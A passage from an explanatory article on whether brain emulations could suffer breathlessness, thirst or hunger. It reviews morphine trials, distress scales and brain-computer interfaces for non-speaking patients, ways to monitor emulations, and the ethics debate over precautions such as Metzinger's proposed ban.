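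Larger trials in patients have been disappointing. *Effect of regular low-dose extended-release morphine on chronic breathlessness* (Ekström, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022) reports the BEAMS trial, which tested slow-release morphine in COPD. *Morphine for chronic breathlessness (MABEL) in the UK* (2025) describes a trial in people with heart or lung disease. In *Fentanyl or morphine for persistent dyspnoea in COPD*, Van Dijk, Mooren and colleagues (2026) gave patients morphine, a skin patch of the opioid fentanyl, and a placebo in turn.

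| Study | Participants | Opioid | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banzett and colleagues | 6 healthy volunteers | One dose of morphine by vein | Discomfort 65 percent lower |
| Ekström and colleagues (BEAMS) | 156 patients | 8 or 16 mg of morphine a day for a week | Worst breathlessness 0.3 points lower out of 10 than with placebo; could be chance |
| MABEL | 140 patients | 5 to 10 mg of morphine twice a day | Worst breathlessness after four weeks 6.19 out of 10, against 6.10 with placebo |
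| Van Dijk and colleagues | 58 patients, of whom 37 finished | 10 mg of morphine twice a day, or a fentanyl patch | No clear difference from placebo in average or worst breathlessness |

In MABEL, there were 15 serious adverse events among people taking morphine and three among those taking the placebo. *Low dose of morphine to relieve dyspnea in acute respiratory failure* (2024) found that morphine brought brief relief but made no difference over 24 hours, and more of the patients who took it needed a breathing tube.

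Dose may explain part of the gap between the results in the laboratory and in patients. Banzett's volunteers received 0.07 mg of morphine per kilogram by vein, or about 5 mg for a 70 kg adult. Morphine is roughly three times as strong by vein as by mouth, so that dose equals about 15 mg swallowed at once. BEAMS spread 8 or 16 mg over a whole day.

The type of breathlessness may also matter. Patients with lung disease often feel effort as well as air hunger, and an earlier laboratory test on breathing effort did not show as clear a benefit from morphine. Patients who feel better might also do more until they are as breathless as before. In MABEL, patients on morphine did about ten more minutes of moderate or vigorous activity a day, but this could be chance, and the BEAMS patients walked no more on morphine. *Should opioids be used for breathlessness and in whom?* points out that in some earlier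 trials everyone could take extra morphine when they needed it, and the placebo groups took slightly more of it, which could have hidden a benefit.

An emulation with fixed breathing and rising carbon dioxide would resemble Banzett's volunteers more than the patients. Virtual morphine might therefore help briefly while developers repaired the simulated body. Sandberg told Ars Technica that virtual painkillers might be far better than real ones. In principle, a programmer could apply the drug's effect only to the cells that produce distress, sparing those that drive breathing. But developers would have to know which neurons have opioid receptors and how each responds, and a wiring map doesn't show this.

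Opioids also affect alertness, reward and learning, so an emulation on constant virtual morphine would be a poor model of the original brain. Opioids would probably not relieve thirst, since morphine often dries the mouth.

### Patients who cannot speak

Doctors already have to look for air hunger in people who can't report it, such as some patients with a breathing tube who are too weak or paralysed to rate their breathlessness. Those who can rate it typically put it near the middle of the scale, according to *Low dose of morphine to relieve dyspnea in acute respiratory failure (OpiDys)*.

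Nurses can use a checklist such as the Respiratory Distress Observation Scale, which scores signs that include a fast heartbeat, use of the neck muscles, flaring nostrils and a frightened expression. Most of these signs depend on working muscles, so the scale would have missed much of the distress of Banzett's paralysed volunteers. It would also miss much of the distress of an emulation whose simulated body had no nostrils or facial muscles.

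Brain recordings avoid this problem but are hard to interpret. Thomas Similowski's group in Paris has found that a small electrical change appears over the cortex just before each breath when people breathe against a resistance. This change shows that the cortex is helping to drive breathing, so it may be a better sign of effort than of air hunger.

The same group has built a device that lets people report breathlessness without moving or speaking. Campion, Navarro-Suné and colleagues (2026), in *SSVEP-based brain–computer interface enabling graded dyspnoea self-report*, tested it on 49 healthy volunteers. In one version, a screen showed two flickering sentences, "Breathing is OK" and "Breathing is difficult". In another, five flickering lights formed a scale of discomfort. Each sentence or light flickered at its own rate, and the visual cortex responds at the same rate as whatever the person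 is looking at. Electrodes on the scalp detected this response, so the computer could identify which sentence or light the volunteer had chosen.

The researchers made breathing uncomfortable by adding resistance or extra carbon dioxide. The first group felt no discomfort from the carbon dioxide, probably because they could breathe more in response, so later groups also had to rebreathe air from a bag. The best version of the two-sentence device scored 0.89 on an accuracy measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and the best set of lights scored 0.84. But across all versions of the two-sentence device, the score fell from 0.86 during normal breathing to 0.74 when breathing was difficult, which is when a patient would need it most.

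The device tracks where a person is looking, but the person has to judge the feeling. Campion and colleagues see this as a strength because they think a patient's own report should take precedence over what others observe. The device can't help someone who is too confused to choose an answer.

### Monitoring an emulation

Developers could record an emulation's choices and the activity of all its neurons without electrodes. For air hunger, the best measure would probably be the gap between the breathing that the emulated brainstem commands and the breathing that the simulated lungs achieve. Doctors can only estimate this gap in patients, but developers could calculate it from the simulation's data. For thirst, developers could monitor the thirst cells in the lamina terminalis. AgRP neurons would be a poorer measure of hunger, because their activity drops as soon as food appears, before any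 is eaten.

The software would have to respond to distress automatically. In a thought experiment by Bradley and Saad, the emulation Emma goes through about ten million subjective years of testing in just under two calendar years. If a single copy ran that fast, a one-second delay by an engineer would last about two months for Emma. An automatic monitor could pause the brain and body together before anyone read the warning.

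Developers could also let the emulation stop its own distress. Mice press a lever to stop artificial thirst, so an emulated mouse could have a lever, and an emulated person a command, that restores normal bodily signals. Frequent use would be a sign of a fault. Lacking control seems to make suffocation more frightening, and either one would give some control back. This approach would miss milder distress, since mice did not press a lever to silence their AgRP neurons, which drive hunger. It would also fail if the emulation couldn't move or learn.

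A human emulation could tell people how it felt. Its report would be useful evidence about which state its brain was in, unless developers had trained it not to complain. In Bradley and Saad's scenario, engineers automatically alter Emma's brain to remove thoughts and behavior they consider a problem. An emulation altered this way might stop saying it was short of breath without becoming any more comfortable. To keep such reports useful, developers would need to leave them out of the targets they tune the emulation to meet.

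Sandberg and the economist Robin Hanson disagree about what an emulation's own report could show. Sandberg told Live Science that asking a human emulation whether it was conscious or in pain would start to provide philosophically relevant information, and that reasoning alone wouldn't settle the question. Hanson argues in *J. Phil. Critique of Ems* that an emulation would believe it was conscious because its brain worked like the original's, but that everyone else would remain unsure and that nobody can imagine what further data would help.

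Hanson's argument is stronger on this point. A faithful emulation would say "I can't breathe" in the same circumstances whether or not it felt anything, because the same processes would produce the words. A complete recording of its neurons could show that its brain was in the state that accompanies severe air hunger in people, but researchers would still need a theory of consciousness to say whether the emulation felt anything.

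### The case for and against precaution

Advocates of precaution argue that this uncertainty is a reason to protect emulations. In *Two Principles for Robot Ethics*, Metzinger (2013) proposed a principle against creating, or even risking, conscious suffering in machines without good reason. He later called for a worldwide ban, initially until 2050, on research that aims to create artificial consciousness or knowingly risks doing so.

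io9's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?* quotes an earlier argument of Metzinger's, that the first conscious machines would be like infants whom scientists had deliberately created with mental impairments. They would feel the effects of their defects, and no ethics committee would include anyone to speak for them. An emulation with badly made lungs would fit this description.

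Bradley and Saad want to delay emulations like Emma until people have resolved the ethical problems. They point out that nobody yet has an incentive to discount emulations' interests, because useful emulations are not imminent. Emulations would also be easy to copy, so one wrong constant in a popular simulated body could affect thousands of them.

The main objection to precautions is that they would burden research on systems that may feel nothing. If Seth is right that consciousness requires life, every effort to keep an emulated mouse comfortable is wasted. Precautions might even harm living animals. Emulated mice could one day replace real ones in some experiments, but laboratories would have less reason to switch if both needed the same approvals and painkillers, so real mice, whose suffering is hardly in doubt, would continue to suffer. A long ban could also delay medical research and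 prevent the creation of emulations whose lives would have been good.

Sandberg's principle is less restrictive than a ban, and it requires little for simple animals, since an emulated fly would deserve no more care than a living one. But it applies regardless of how accurate the emulation is. A crude model of a mouse brain, with one rule for the strength of every synapse, would get the same protection as a nearly perfect copy. Protection could instead increase with accuracy, which would place few restrictions on much of today's research. However, the early, inaccurate emulations that would then get the least protection are also the most likely to have faulty bodies.

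Whether a measure is justified depends as much on the work and disruption it involves as on the chance that an emulation can feel. Checking that simulated carbon dioxide isn't stuck at 50 mmHg takes little work and doesn't spoil an experiment, so it is worth doing even if that chance is small. Permanent satiety or virtual morphine could make the results useless, and a ban would stop the research altogether, so these measures need a stronger justification.

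Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, treats protecting emulations as mainly a question of how to design institutions, and prefers several competing agencies to one central authority. If one agency neglected an emulation, another might help. But developers might also choose the most lenient agency, so all the agencies would need access to the same records of bodily signals.

Someone also has to decide what happens after a monitor detects distress. Deleting the emulation would end the distress but might also be a kind of killing. Sandberg told Live Science that people would have a duty to care for emulations damaged by flawed brain scans. If only the simulated body is at fault, developers can keep the emulation paused while they repair the body, then restart it once the body can breathe, drink and eat.
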